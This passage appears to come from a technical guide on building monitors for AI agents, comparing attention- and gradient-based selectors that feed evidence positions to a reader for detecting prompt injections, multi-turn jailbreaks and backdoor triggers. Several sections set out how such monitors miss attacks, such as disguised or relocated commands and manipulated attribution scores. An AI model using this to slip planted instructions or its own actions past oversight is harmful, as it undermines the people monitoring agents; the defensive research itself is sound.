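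A gradient measures how the output responds to small changes, which can reach it by two routes. If $v_j$ changes, the output moves by $a_j$ times as much. If the raw score $u_j$ changes, all the weights shift, because they must still add up to 1. The slope of weight $a_k$ is $a_k(1 - a_k)$ with respect to its own score and $-a_k a_j$ with respect to another score $u_j$, so

$$\frac{\partial o}{\partial u_j} = a_j v_j - a_j \sum_k a_k v_k = a_j (v_j - o).$$

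When the head puts almost all its weight on one position, $o$ nearly equals that position's value, so the bracket for that position is close to zero. For every other position, $a_j$ is close to zero. The gradient through the scores therefore vanishes as attention concentrates on one position, which is one form of saturation. With weights of 0.999 and 0.001 and values of 5 and 0, the first position supplies the whole output of 4.995, but the gradient through its score is only about 0.005. The gradient through its value is still 0.999, so the position doesn't disappear from a gradient ranking altogether.

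The two rankings can also reverse when attention is less certain. Suppose the target output depends on a single component of $o$:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight $a_j$ | **0.9** | 0.1 |
| Useful component of the value $v_j$ | 0 | 5 |
| Contribution $a_j v_j$ | 0 | **0.5** |
| Slope through the value | **0.9** | 0.1 |
| Slope through the score | −0.45 | 0.45 |

If the monitor can read only one position, attention selects position 1. Gradient times input, applied to the value vectors, gives each position's contribution and selects position 2. The norm of the gradient with respect to the value vector selects position 1, because it equals the attention weight. A selector that uses the gradient norm will therefore tend to agree with attention more than one that uses gradient times input. A builder who sees a disagreement should first check which formula produced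 it.

Neither ranking is automatically right for a monitor. A useful component of 0 means that position 1 adds nothing to this target output through this head, but the hidden state at position 1 may still contain evidence that a probe could detect.

### Attention sinks

The reversed ranking is common in practice because of attention sinks, positions that receive heavy attention whatever the text is about. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines a sink as a token that receives a lot of attention but carries little information. A widely discussed explanation is that softmax weights must add up to 1, so even when no token is relevant to a head, its weight has to go somewhere, usually to the first token or a delimiter.

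Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, counted a head as having a sink if it gave the first token more than 0.3 of its attention on average. In the base version of LLaMA3-8B, 99% of heads met this condition on natural text and 91% did on random tokens. The first token's value vectors were much smaller than those of other tokens, so the heads attended to it heavily but copied little from it. When the input was one token repeated, the sink disappeared because every position had the same hidden state.

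A selector can leave the first token out of the ranking so that it doesn't use up part of the budget, but sinks at other positions are harder to identify. Su and colleagues describe a published criterion that requires a token to receive 1,000 times the average attention. This criterion would never find a sink in a 400-token transcript, because each position's weights add up to 1, so the average token receives a total of 1 and no token can receive more than 400.

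Filtering by token type is another option. *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2026) found that the sinks in one translation model were language tags and punctuation, wherever they occurred, and recommends keeping only content tokens in any analysis based on attention. A monitor that followed this recommendation could miss evidence positions at full stops. The builder can check for this by running the reader on a sample of heavily attended punctuation marks.

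Newer architectures may change how much of this applies. Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, cite a 15-billion-parameter model that put 46.7% of its attention on the first token. A learned gate that lets a head output nothing reduced this to 4.8%. The gate didn't have that effect in their own models of about a million parameters. They also describe Kimi K3, in which 69 of 93 layers use linear attention. Those layers keep a running summary of the text instead of a separate weight for each position, so an attention ranking can use only the other 24.

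### The 2019 dispute

In 2019, before most current chat models existed, researchers began to argue publicly about whether attention weights explain a model's decisions. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) mainly studied classifiers with one attention layer on top of a BiLSTM, a network that processes the text in both directions. It compared how attention and gradients ranked the words, using Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for the same order, 0 for no relation and −1 for the reverse order. It also tested a simpler model in which each hidden state depends on only one word.

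| Task | $\tau$ with BiLSTM | $\tau$ with one word per hidden state |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of single sentences | 0.34 to 0.36 | 0.60 to 0.61 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 0.43 to 0.44 | 0.67 to 0.68 |
| Hockey or baseball | 0.07 to 0.21 | 0.75 to 0.79 |
| Diabetes in hospital notes | 0.40 to 0.42 | 0.75 |
| Questions that need two facts | −0.02 | 0.68 |

Mixing between positions explains the low figures better than vanishing score gradients, which can't be the cause because Jain and Wallace blocked the gradient from flowing through the attention scores. In the simpler model, a word can affect the output only through its own hidden state, so its gradient contains its attention weight as a factor and some agreement is built in. In the BiLSTM, a word also affects the output through its neighbours' hidden states. Language models mix positions in every layer, which is a reason to expect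 attention and gradients to disagree there too.

Jain and Wallace then changed the attention weights while keeping the hidden states fixed. Shuffling the weights often barely changed the prediction. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but moved the prediction by no more than 0.01. For one negative film review, the new weights highlighted "was" instead of "waste", and the prediction stayed the same. They concluded that a map of attention weights can't show that the highlighted words caused the decision, but they didn't treat gradients as the correct answer either.

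Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlations but disputed the second experiment. A model computes its attention weights with parameters trained together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace had replaced the weights separately for each text, so no single model had to produce all the alternatives. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that finding another explanation doesn't make the first one false.

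They added four tests:

- They fixed the attention weights to be equal everywhere. On two news datasets this cost less than one point of F1, so attention hardly mattered there and those datasets couldn't settle the argument.
- They trained eight models from different random starts, to see how much attention varies without any deliberate manipulation. On the diabetes task it already varied a lot for negative cases.
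- They trained one adversarial model per dataset to match the original predictions while using different attention. This worked, but the attention patterns were less extreme than Jain and Wallace's.
- They used fixed attention weights to guide a simpler classifier that processed each word without its neighbours.

The last test most closely resembles a selector with a separate reader. On film reviews, the simpler classifier scored an F1 of 0.863 with equal weights, 0.888 with weights it learned itself, 0.905 with the BiLSTM's weights and 0.700 with the adversarial weights. The BiLSTM's weights beat equal weights on all four datasets in this test, so they carried information about which words were useful to another model.

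Jain and Wallace showed that attention and gradients can rank words very differently, and that different attention patterns can produce the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that trained attention can still be informative. A monitor's builder can accept both results. The selector uses the weights the model computed, and these only need to lead the reader to evidence, even if other weights would have given the same reply.

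*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), which studied instructions not to use a particular word, supports the caution about causes. In cases where the model would very probably have used the word without the instruction, attention to the forbidden word averaged 0.011 when the model disobeyed and 0.012 when it obeyed. Attention to "Do not" was 0.006 in both. The weights therefore didn't show whether the instruction had worked. This is a flaw if attention is used to explain the model's behavior, but it could be useful in a monitor, because a planted command might attract attention even when the assistant ignores it.

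### Disagreement is common among explanation methods

*Order in the Court* (2021) compared attention with several attribution methods and found low agreement overall, especially on a transformer, so attention isn't unusual in disagreeing with other methods. The paper argues that a lack of correlation between two methods doesn't show how good either one is. If gradient methods also disagree with one another, we have no reason to treat one of them as the standard that attention must match.

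*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) reports interviews with practitioners, who saw different top features as a key sign that two explanations disagree. It therefore proposes feature agreement, the share of the top $k$ features that two methods have in common. *Let's Agree to Disagree* (2024) applies the same measure to models that summarise articles. For a selector, feature agreement is the share of the reader's input that would stay the same if the builder switched methods.

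### AgentWatcher

An attention-based selector already exists in a complete monitor for prompt injections. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWatcher*, designed it for agents that read outside text, such as web pages and emails, before acting. It works as follows:

1. A language model processes the user's task, the outside text and the agent's proposed action in one forward pass. This can be a different model from the agent, so the method also works when the agent's own weights are secret.
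2. The selector averages the attention from the action's tokens to each token of the outside text, over all layers and heads.
3. It finds the 10-token window with the highest mean attention. Wang and colleagues expect such a window to contain sink tokens that gather information about a passage.
4. It extends the window by 150 tokens to the left and 50 to the right, then repeats the search until it has three separate passages.
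5. A monitor model receives the passages, the user's task, the proposed action and a list of written rules about what counts as an injection. It writes a short justification and a yes-or-no verdict.

The longer extension to the left suits models that attend only backwards, where a delimiter can gather information only from the text before it. The three passages contain up to $3 \times 210 = 630$ tokens, which would cover all of the 400-token example transcript, so this selector leaves text out only when transcripts are longer. Since it ranks only the outside text, a sink at the start of the prompt can't take one of the three places.

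AgentWatcher reduced the attack success rate from 22% to at most 1% on AgentDojo, a set of agent tasks with planted instructions. The share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 73% to 71%. On WASP, which tests web agents, attack success fell from 31% to 2%.

A separate comparison changed only the way of choosing the text. The figures below are averages over six sets of long documents with two attacks each:

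| Text that the monitor model reads | Mean attack success |
|---|---|
| No monitor | 48.3% |
| All the outside text | 3.1% |
| Fixed segments, chosen by average attention | 6.2% |
| Fixed segments, chosen by the action's likelihood | 3.4% |
| AgentWatcher's extended windows | 1.7% |

Choosing fixed segments by average attention worked worse than not selecting at all. Wang and colleagues attribute the weaker results of fixed segments to injections that cross a segment boundary. The surrounding text can evidently matter as much as the score, and a gradient selector with a text-based reader could use the same windows. But none of the methods compared used gradients, so the experiment doesn't show whether attention was a better signal than gradients.

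Attack success doesn't measure selector recall, because a missed injection doesn't appear in the results if the agent would have ignored it anyway. On one question-answering dataset, only 13% of the simpler attacks succeeded without any defence. On AgentDojo, reading all the outside text gave the same attack success rates as reading only the selected windows, so selection had no measured security benefit. A detection takes 8.2 seconds on one A100 processor, and Wang and colleagues recommend running the monitor only before risky actions.

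### Learning which heads to use

Averaging over all heads gives a head that tracks the source of an answer the same say as one that mostly attends to a sink. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, replace the average with a weighted sum. For a piece of text $i$, their method, AT2, computes

$$\text{score}_i = \sum_{\ell, h} \theta_{\ell h} A_{\ell h i},$$

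where $A_{\ell h i}$ is the attention that the reply pays to piece $i$ in head $h$ of layer $\ell$, and $\theta_{\ell h}$ is a learned coefficient for that head.

To learn the coefficients, they remove random pieces of text from 2,000 training examples, 32 times each, and record how the probability of the original reply changes. They then fit the coefficients so that the summed scores of the remaining pieces predict these changes.

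Training AT2's coefficients takes about as much compute as 64,000 forward passes, but the coefficients then work on new texts. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that coefficients trained on general instructions did about as well as those trained on the task itself. AT2 consistently outperformed both average attention and a gradient norm on two measures: how far the reply's log-probability fell after removing the five highest-scoring pieces, and how well the scores predicted the effects of random removals. Computing AT2's scores took less than half as long as a forward pass and less than an eighth as long as a backward pass.

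That is good evidence against choosing a gradient norm merely because it sounds more causal. But AT2 learns to predict influence on the reply, and text can influence the reply without being evidence of a threat. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, fixed segments chosen by AT2 left a mean attack success of 4.3%, which was better than average attention but worse than reading everything. A builder with labelled transcripts could instead fit the coefficients to predict which positions the reader recognises as evidence.

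### Multiplying attention and gradients

A selector can also combine attention and gradients into one score. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) describes an earlier experiment by Serrano and Smith, who removed words in ranked order until a classifier's decision changed. Combining each attention weight with its gradient identified important words better than attention alone.

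Das, Chen and Bhuyan (2025), in *Unmasking Backdoors*, use a product to detect backdoors. In this attack, someone poisons a model's training data so that a trigger, such as the rare token "cf", causes a chosen wrong answer. If $r_i$ is the total attention token $i$ receives, $g_i$ is its gradient norm, and $\bar r$ and $\bar g$ are the averages over the text, the token's score is

$$c_i = (r_i - \bar r) \cdot \frac{g_i}{\bar g}.$$

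The defence uses the highest score in the text to decide whether to flag it. It then changes one or two characters of the most suspicious tokens and classifies the text again.

On BERT, this reduced attack success to zero for three attacks on three datasets. On news articles, the product also left fewer successful attacks than attention or gradients alone. The weakest result was for ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, on short film-review sentences. One attack still succeeded 20.1% of the time, and accuracy on clean text was 81.5%, about ten points below most other defences. Das and colleagues had set ALBERT's threshold at the 65th percentile of clean scores, which flags about 35% of clean texts. That may be tolerable when flagging a text only changes a few characters, but a monitor with that many false alarms would be useless.

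The product works for triggers because a trigger dominates both attention and gradient, but it is risky when the two disagree. Each position's attention adds up to 1, so the average attention a token receives, $\bar r$, is also 1. A token that receives 4 units of attention and has three times the average gradient scores $(4 - 1) \times 3 = 9$, but one that receives 0.5 units and has ten times the average gradient scores $(0.5 - 1) \times 10 = -5$, below every token with above-average attention. A planted command with a strong gradient and little attention would therefore fall to the bottom of the ranking.

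### Checking a disagreement

A different target output can change a ranking by itself, so a comparison of attention and gradients should use the same model, reply tokens and eligible positions, with the first token excluded from those positions.

The next step is to count the positions that both methods select. Two random selections of 20 positions from 400 have about a 1.3% chance of sharing four or more. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) uses the same hypergeometric calculation to test overlaps between sets of attention heads. If attention and gradients share eight positions, the overlap is far above chance, but each selection still contains 12 positions that the other leaves out, and the evidence could be among them.

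To see which of the disputed positions matter, the builder can sample transcripts with low overlap. For each transcript, the builder removes the 12 attention-only positions and records how much the target output falls, then restores them and does the same for the 12 gradient-only positions. The builder must use the same removal method for both groups because, as *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* notes, masking and replacing tokens can give different results.

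*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) compared attribution methods on 60 model errors by masking each method's top-ranked tokens until the model no longer preferred the wrong token. A plain gradient needed 3.7 masked tokens on average and succeeded in 96.7% of cases. The better of two methods based on layer-wise relevance propagation needed 1.7 on average and always succeeded.

Removing a position still measures its influence on the target, and an influential position may be useless to the reader, so the builder should also run the reader on each group of 12 positions. If the reader detects the threat only in the attention-only group, that group contains the better evidence, even if removing the gradient-only group changes the target more.

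### Union or intersection

After testing both selectors on transcripts with a known threat, the builder can pass on every position that either selects, their union, or only the positions that both select, their intersection. Suppose attention finds an evidence position in 70% of harmful transcripts, gradients find one in 60%, and both succeed in 50%. The recall of the union is

$$0.7 + 0.6 - 0.5 = 0.8.$$

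The intersection has a recall of 0.5 if the selectors always find the same evidence position when both succeed. If they sometimes find different ones, the shared positions may contain no evidence, which would lower recall below 0.5. If the selectors' successes were independent, both would succeed in only $0.7 \times 0.6 = 42\%$ of transcripts, and the union would have a recall of 0.88. Here they tend to fail on the same transcripts, so adding the second selector improves recall less.

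The union is usually the better choice for a monitor, since a discarded evidence position can't be recovered later. Its price is extra reading. With eight shared positions and a verbalizer that writes 130 tokens per position, the costs are:

| Positions passed to the reader | Number | Tokens written | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 20 | 2,600 | 0.7 |
| Gradients only | 20 | 2,600 | 0.6 |
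| Union | 32 | 4,160 | 0.8 |
| Intersection | 8 | 1,040 | at most 0.5 |

The union contains 60% more positions than either selection, and would contain twice as many if the two did not overlap. Part of its higher recall may come from reading more positions. A fair test would also give attention alone and gradients alone 32 positions each. If attention alone then reaches a recall of 0.8, the monitor can drop the gradients and skip the backward pass.

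Using only the positions that both attention and gradients select makes sense mainly when acting on a wrong position does harm, as when a defence alters the selected text, or when the reader can handle only a few positions. Even then, the builder should compare this intersection with the top eight positions from attention alone, which take the same amount of reading and may contain evidence more often.

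## How a missed position becomes a missed detection

The monitor's detection rate depends on selector recall, but also on whether the reader recognises the threat in the selected positions and how often it raises a false alarm.

### The detection formula

Take 1,000 harmful transcripts and three rates:

- $g$ is selector recall.
- $t$ is the share that the reader flags when it has received evidence.
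- $f$ is the share that the reader flags when it has received none.

The selector passes evidence for $1000g$ transcripts, and the reader flags $1000gt$ of them. In the other $1000(1 - g)$ it flags $1000(1 - g)f$. Adding the two groups and dividing by 1,000 gives the detection rate:

$$D = g\,t + (1 - g)\,f.$$

With $g = 0.8$, $t = 0.95$ and $f = 0.01$, the monitor flags $760 + 2 = 762$ transcripts, or 76.2%.

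The second term contributes little, and raising $f$ to increase it would usually mean more false alarms. Without evidence, the reader's input is ordinary text, so $f$ will usually be close to the false-positive rate on harmless inputs. Suppose $g = 0.5$ and the reader never fails when it has evidence. Then $D = 0.5 + 0.5f$, and detecting 80% of attacks would require $f = 0.6$, which means flagging about 60% of harmless inputs too.

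Solving the formula for $g$ gives the recall that a target detection rate requires:

$$g = \frac{D - f}{t - f}.$$

For 90% detection with $t = 0.95$ and $f = 0.01$, the selector has to find evidence in 94.7% of harmful transcripts.

AUROC falls in the same way. If harmful inputs without evidence get the same scores as harmless inputs, the reader ranks them above harmless ones half the time. If a fraction $g$ of harmful inputs have evidence, and the reader's AUROC on those is $A$, the whole monitor's AUROC is $gA + (1 - g)/2$. With $A = 0.99$ and $g = 0.5$, that is 0.745.

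### What a better reader can change

The reader's verdict depends only on the selected positions, so if an attack and a harmless transcript lead to identical selections, every reader gives both the same verdict. At a selector recall of $g = 0.5$, replacing a reader that catches 95% of attacks with a perfect one raises detection by 2.5 percentage points, while keeping the original reader and raising selector recall by five points raises it by 4.7.

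In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) compared probes that read different positions and used different classifiers to detect malicious prompts from the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B. They then added ordinary typing errors near the end of each message, changing about three characters on average. At a 1% false-positive rate, a linear probe at the last position of the user's message caught 97.4% of malicious prompts before the errors and 85.4% after. Choosing a new threshold couldn't restore the original performance. A small neural network at the same position lost 12.5 points, about as much as the linear probe's 12.0, while probes that used every position lost at most half a point. The more powerful classifier didn't help even though the typing errors only damaged the evidence at that position, which is a milder problem than a selector leaving the evidence out.

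A better reader may raise $g$ by recognising the threat from positions where a weaker one finds nothing, such as the hidden state at a full stop after the planted command. The builder should measure $g$ again after changing the reader. A guard model that receives only the selected words can't benefit in this way, because a full stop on its own contains no trace of the command.

### Why the failure looks like a confident "safe"

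Suppose that, in the 400-token transcript, the selector passes 20 positions from the ordinary part of the web page and none that reveals the planted command. The reader receives only harmless text and gives it a low score, as it should. Kramár and colleagues sent uncertain cases to a stronger monitor, but that wouldn't catch this error because the score isn't borderline.

Systems that answer questions from retrieved documents have a similar problem. *Sufficient Context* (2024) found that when the documents didn't contain enough information, language models made up an answer more often than they declined to answer, especially when a question required several facts. The answer itself gives little sign that information was missing. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (2026) used questions about invented news, which a model can't answer from memory, and compared sufficient sets of passages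 with insufficient ones. Four methods that tried to distinguish the sets by examining the model's answer scored between 0.503 and 0.520, where 0.5 is chance.

These systems write answers and don't classify threats, so their numbers don't apply to a monitor. A monitor may be worse off, because a question indicates what information should be there, whereas most transcripts contain no attack. A builder can make the limitation visible by recording coverage with each verdict, for example by reporting "no threat found in 20 of 400 positions" instead of "safe", which would be inaccurate.

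### Gradient selection on multi-turn jailbreaks

The best available estimate of $g$ for gradients on safety data comes from MTAG-Bench, a dataset of 4,167 conversations that Subramanian and colleagues published in September 2026. Some of the conversations are multi-turn jailbreaks, and the task is to find the user's turns and phrases that led to the unsafe reply.

They defined evidence by experiment:

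1. Take a conversation in which the model gave an unsafe reply, and choose a user turn or phrase that may have contributed.
2. Replace it with neutral text, such as a request to summarise the discussion so far.
3. Replay the conversation with the other user turns unchanged, so that the model writes new replies.
4. Have a judge model score how unsafe the result is, and compare this with the original score.

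A fall of at least 0.40 in the unsafe score counts as strong evidence, and a fall of 0.25 to 0.40 as weak evidence. Before each trial, the researchers replayed the unaltered conversation and discarded the trial if the replay didn't exactly match the stored conversation. This procedure captures effects that build up over later turns, which deleting words from a fixed transcript would miss.

They compared two gradient methods with MTAG-Probe, the model they had trained to locate evidence. The target output was the average per-token log-probability of the first unsafe reply the model actually gave. Integrated gradients used 32 steps and a zero-embedding baseline for the user's text. Both gradient methods ignored negative contributions. The model was Llama-3-8B or Qwen2.5-32B, depending on the source of the conversation.

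The comparison covers 146 harmful test conversations with a stored unsafe reply, but each measure could be computed for only some of them. For a selector that can choose only one turn, the relevant measure is whether the top-ranked turn is an evidence turn. Average precision summarises how far the evidence turns rank above the others.

| Method | Top-ranked turn contains evidence (109 conversations) | Average precision for turns (86) | AUROC for characters within turns (99) |
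|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 49.5% | 76.0% | 0.533 |
| Gradient times input | 71.6% | 83.1% | 0.517 |
| MTAG-Probe | 83.5% | 91.5% | 0.944 |

The percentages in the first column correspond to 54, 78 and 91 of the 109 conversations. With so few conversations, each percentage is uncertain by seven to nine points either way. The figures may also overstate how well all three methods work. In 23 conversations, every turn that Subramanian and colleagues had assessed was evidence, so any method would have succeeded there if the ranking covered only assessed turns.

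MTAG-Probe had an advantage over the gradient methods because it was trained on labels produced by the same replacement procedure, while they had no training. A check with human annotators suggests that it learned more than the quirks of that procedure. In 99.1% of the 117 conversations that two annotators both judged at least partly unsafe, its choices included a turn that each annotator considered essential. A method that masks one turn at a time reached 70.9% when choosing the same number of turns. The check didn't include the gradient methods.

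The labels contain errors. Both annotators confirmed the unsafe outcome in 84.2% of the conversations with strong evidence from replay, but in only 41.9% of those where the label came from judge models alone. Most of the turn evidence comes from the first group.

Within turns, the gradient methods ranked characters hardly better than chance. Subramanian and colleagues explain that a gradient measures the effect of a tiny change, while their labels measure the effect of replacing text and letting the model reply again. These effects can differ when an effect is spread over a phrase or saturates. They didn't test this explanation, and it doesn't account for why integrated gradients ranked turns less well, since that method should handle saturation better. The zero-embedding baseline is a plausible cause because it can give the earliest tokens too much weight, and 32 steps may be too few. Integrated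 gradients did well in the steering experiments of *GrAInS*, so its usefulness depends on the task.

A selector with an AUROC near 0.5 can still find evidence when most of the text is evidence. In the text used for that measure, 82.4% of characters were evidence, so even a random choice would usually have included some. But this text averaged only about 150 characters per conversation, so the result is of little use for judging how well a selector would find a short phrase in a long transcript.

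Another result from the same work is a reason not to infer $g$ from how well a model classifies. When Subramanian and colleagues removed the part of MTAG-Probe that relates turns to one another, its average precision at detecting unsafe conversations rose from 94.5% to 97.5%. But deleting the words it ranked highest then reversed only 17.0% of its "unsafe" verdicts, down from 48.4%.

### Putting the figures into the formula

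Suppose a monitor shows its reader only the top-ranked turn. The table uses the three success rates as $g$ and assumes $t = 0.95$ and $f = 0.01$. The table is an illustration, not a result of the study, which had no second-stage reader. The last column assumes that 1% of transcripts are harmful and that the monitor flags 1% of harmless ones.

| Selector | $g$ | Detection rate | Detection rate with a perfect reader | Share of "safe" transcripts that are harmful |
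|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.495 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.53% |
| Gradient times input | 0.716 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.32% |
| MTAG-Probe | 0.835 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.21% |

With integrated gradients, a "safe" verdict only lowers the chance of harm from 1% to about half a percent.

The assumed $t$ is probably too high for these attacks. A jailbreak over several turns often consists of requests that look innocent one at a time, so a reader shown only the right turn may still not recognise the threat. The gradient methods also had the advantage of using the unsafe reply itself as their target. A monitor that acts before the model replies would have to guess that reply. Most monitors could pass the reader more than one turn, though, which would raise $g$.

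### When the same inputs defeat both stages

The formula is exact if $t$ is measured on the inputs for which this selector passed evidence. If a builder instead measures $t$ by giving the reader hand-picked evidence positions from every harmful input, multiplying it by $g$ assumes that the two stages fail independently.

They may not. Take 500 plain attacks and 500 disguised ones, and ignore $f$ for simplicity:

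| Attack | Selector recall | Reader's detection rate with evidence | Attacks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.95 | 0.99 | 470 of 500 |
| Disguised | 0.45 | 0.71 | 160 of 500 |
| All | 0.70 | 0.85 | 630 of 1,000 |

Multiplying the averages gives $0.70 \times 0.85 = 59.5\%$, but the monitor detects 63%. The overall rate is higher than the product because attacks that are hard for the selector tend to be hard for the reader too, so the reader would have missed some of the attacks that the selector loses.

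The shared difficulty still matters for two reasons. First, an attacker who learns to disguise every attack reduces the detection rate from 63% to 32%. Second, a perfect selector would recover only 220 of the 300 lost attacks. The builder might expect it to recover 270, because the reader flags 90% of the attacks for which it receives evidence (630 of 700). But most of the lost attacks are disguised, and the reader is worse at detecting those.

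The selector and the monitor can also fail on different inputs. For example, repeating a command may saturate the gradient while making the threat more obvious to a reader. If the selector recalls in the table were swapped, the monitor would detect only 56%, less than the product of the averages.

Correlated misses do the most damage when the builder relies on a second monitor as a backup. *Agentic Security* (2026), a review of language models for testing computer defences, analyses a related arrangement in which one model checks another's findings. In its example, the check raises the share of findings that are genuine from 14% to 57% if the two models err independently. The review warns that models from the same family tend to fail on the same inputs, and shows that the benefit shrinks to nothing as the second model repeats more of the first one's mistakes.

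The same reasoning applies to missed attacks. Suppose the first monitor misses 30% of attacks. With a backup that fails independently and misses 20%, the two together miss 6%. If the backup instead repeats the first monitor's mistake in half of the cases the first one missed, and misses 20% of the rest, together they miss $0.3 \times (0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.2) = 18\%$. *Agentic Security* recommends a second stage that differs in some important respect, such as a model from another provider, another kind of evidence or a rule-based check. A gradient selector and a probe on the same model's hidden states differ little in this sense, so a guard model that reads the full text is a better backup for them than a second probe.

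### When the selector changes after the probe's training

The rate $t$ also depends on which evidence positions the selector passes. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that probes for made-up statements depend critically on the position they read. Probes usually read the last token the model has written, but the hidden state there often reflects repetition or topic drift. The paper uses the last token of the first sentence instead.

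A probe trained on selected positions learns what harmful and harmless text look like at those positions. If the builder later changes the target output or the baseline, or updates the model, the selector will pass different positions to the probe. Suppose the scores of harmless and harmful transcripts are normally distributed with the same spread, and the threshold gives a 1% false-positive rate and a 95% detection rate. If the new positions raise all scores by one standard deviation, the false-positive rate rises to 9%. If they lower all scores by the same amount, detection falls to 74%. Either shift can happen without any change to the probe, and even if selector recall improves.

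Kramár and colleagues found that such an effect can be large. Their probe flagged 43.97% of long harmless prompts when it was trained with a weighted average over positions but tested with the highest score from each attention head. A probe trained with the highest-score rule flagged 7.76% of those prompts and missed 0.4% of long attacks. However, a version with 20 attention heads flagged 82.14% of the harmless prompts, even though its training matched its use. Matching training to use is therefore sensible but doesn't guarantee a low false-alarm rate.

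The safest practice is to treat the selector, probe and threshold as one unit with one version number. After any change to the selector, the builder should retrain the probe on the new selections, or at least set the threshold again and check detection on known attacks.

### Selection and false alarms

If each position in a harmless transcript independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of crossing the threshold, reading 20 random positions instead of all 400 cuts the share of harmless transcripts that trigger a false alarm from 3.9% to 0.2%.

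But a selector doesn't choose at random. *Robust Hallucination Detection in LLMs via Adaptive Token Selection* (2025) describes a detector that reads the $k$ tokens it scores as most suspicious. In a text without hallucinations, those are the harmless tokens that most resemble hallucinations. A gradient selector can have a similar effect. If its target is a tool call that sends data, it will tend to select the user's genuine request to email a report in a harmless transcript. If the selected positions cross the threshold 20 times as often as average ones, reading 20 of them causes a false alarm in 3.9% of harmless transcripts, and the advantage over reading every position disappears.

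A lower threshold is therefore appropriate if the selected harmless positions look ordinary, but a higher one may be necessary if they look suspicious, and raising it lowers $t$. Small changes matter because attacks are rare. When Kramár and colleagues set their thresholds, they gave false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of missed attacks. *Robust Hallucination Detection* also uses the suspicious-looking harmless tokens as training examples, which is a good way to teach a probe the difference before adjusting its threshold.

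### End-to-end results from text classification

Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, measured both stages together, on reviews rather than threats. They used FRESH, Jain and colleagues' two-stage design, with a version of BERT at each stage. The table shows F1 on three sets of reviews, where guessing would give about 50. Scaled attention multiplies each attention weight by its gradient.

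| Text given to the classifier | IMDB, 2% of tokens | Yelp, 10% | Single sentences, 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 91.1 | 96.9 | 90.1 |
| Scaled attention | 87.9 | 94.0 | 87.7 |
| DeepLIFT | 87.2 | 93.6 | 84.4 |
| Attention | 80.4 | 90.4 | 81.1 |
| Gradient times input | 59.8 | 70.5 | 76.3 |
| Integrated gradients | 59.7 | 71.9 | 76.8 |

On IMDB, the classifier was nearly useless with integrated gradients but scored only three points below the full-text model with scaled attention at the same budget. Scaled attention also uses gradients, so gradients as such weren't the problem. Chrysostomou and Aletras conclude that integrated gradients and gradient times input failed to identify the relevant words at a 2% budget. The example transcript has a larger budget of 5%, but a single planted command could be harder to find than a review's opinion, which is usually expressed more than once.

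They also checked whether faithfulness tests could predict these results. One test keeps only the top-scoring words and the other removes them, and each measures how the original model's prediction changes. Across 18 combinations of training and test data, only four correlations with the second classifier's F1 were statistically significant, so a builder can't rely on a deletion test to choose a selector. Agreement between models did not predict the results any better. Integrated gradients and gradient times input ranked words similarly in models trained on different kinds of reviews, but they led to the worst classifiers.

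Selection can make a classifier much less able to handle new kinds of text. The Yelp classifier with scaled attention scored 94.0 on Yelp reviews but 59.3 on single sentences about films, where a classifier trained on full Yelp reviews scored 86.8.

No safety-monitoring study found so far measures a gradient selector and a probe together, from the choice of positions to the final verdict, or reports $g$, $t$ and $f$ for the same gradient-based monitor on the same attacks. The defences from Token Highlighter and from Zhang and colleagues select by gradient but have no reader, while AgentWatcher has a reader but selects by attention. MTAG-Bench gives a rough estimate of $g$ but has no reader.

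### How each weakness changes the verdict

The weaknesses of gradient scores all act on the verdict through these three rates:

| Weakness | What the reader tends to receive | Effect on the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong target output | Text that shapes an ordinary reply | $g$ is low for every attack that the target doesn't cover, and the monitor reports "safe" |
| Saturation | Minor words that still have a slope | $g$ falls most for repeated or highly effective attacks, including ones the reader would easily recognise |
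| Unsuitable baseline | Text that differs most from the baseline | $g$ falls for threats that resemble the baseline, and changing the baseline can also shift $t$ and the false-alarm rate |
| Insensitivity to learned weights | The same kinds of position in every transcript | Detection depends on where the attack is, so $g$ can look high in tests and collapse when an attacker moves the command |
| Disagreement with attention | Only the positions that the chosen method prefers | $g$ falls if the evidence is among the rejected positions; passing both selections raises $g$ but gives more chances for false alarms |

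These effects can occur even if no attacker knows about the selector, but an attacker can also manipulate attribution scores without changing the model's output.

The toy model shows the whole sequence. Suppose the reader recognises either harmful phrase, $a$ or $b$, without fail and never raises a false alarm on the harmless word $c$. With a budget of one position, the verdict depends entirely on the selector:

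| Selector | Position passed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | $c$ | Safe |
| Integrated gradients from $(0, 0, 0)$ | $a$ or $b$ | Harmful |
| Integrated gradients from $(1, 0, 0)$ | $c$ | Safe |

When the selector passes $c$, the reader correctly classifies the word as harmless, and the monitor misses the attack in the transcript. Deleting both harmful phrases would leave $c$ as the only position to pass, so the reader would receive the same input from the clean transcript as from the attack.

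A budget of two would be enough here. Gradient times input gives $c$ the highest score and both phrases zero, so the monitor reads $c$ and one of the phrases, and raises the alarm. In a transcript with 300 harmless positions that each have a small positive score, the phrases would rank below all of them, so the budget would need to be at least 301.

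## Testing a selector before relying on it

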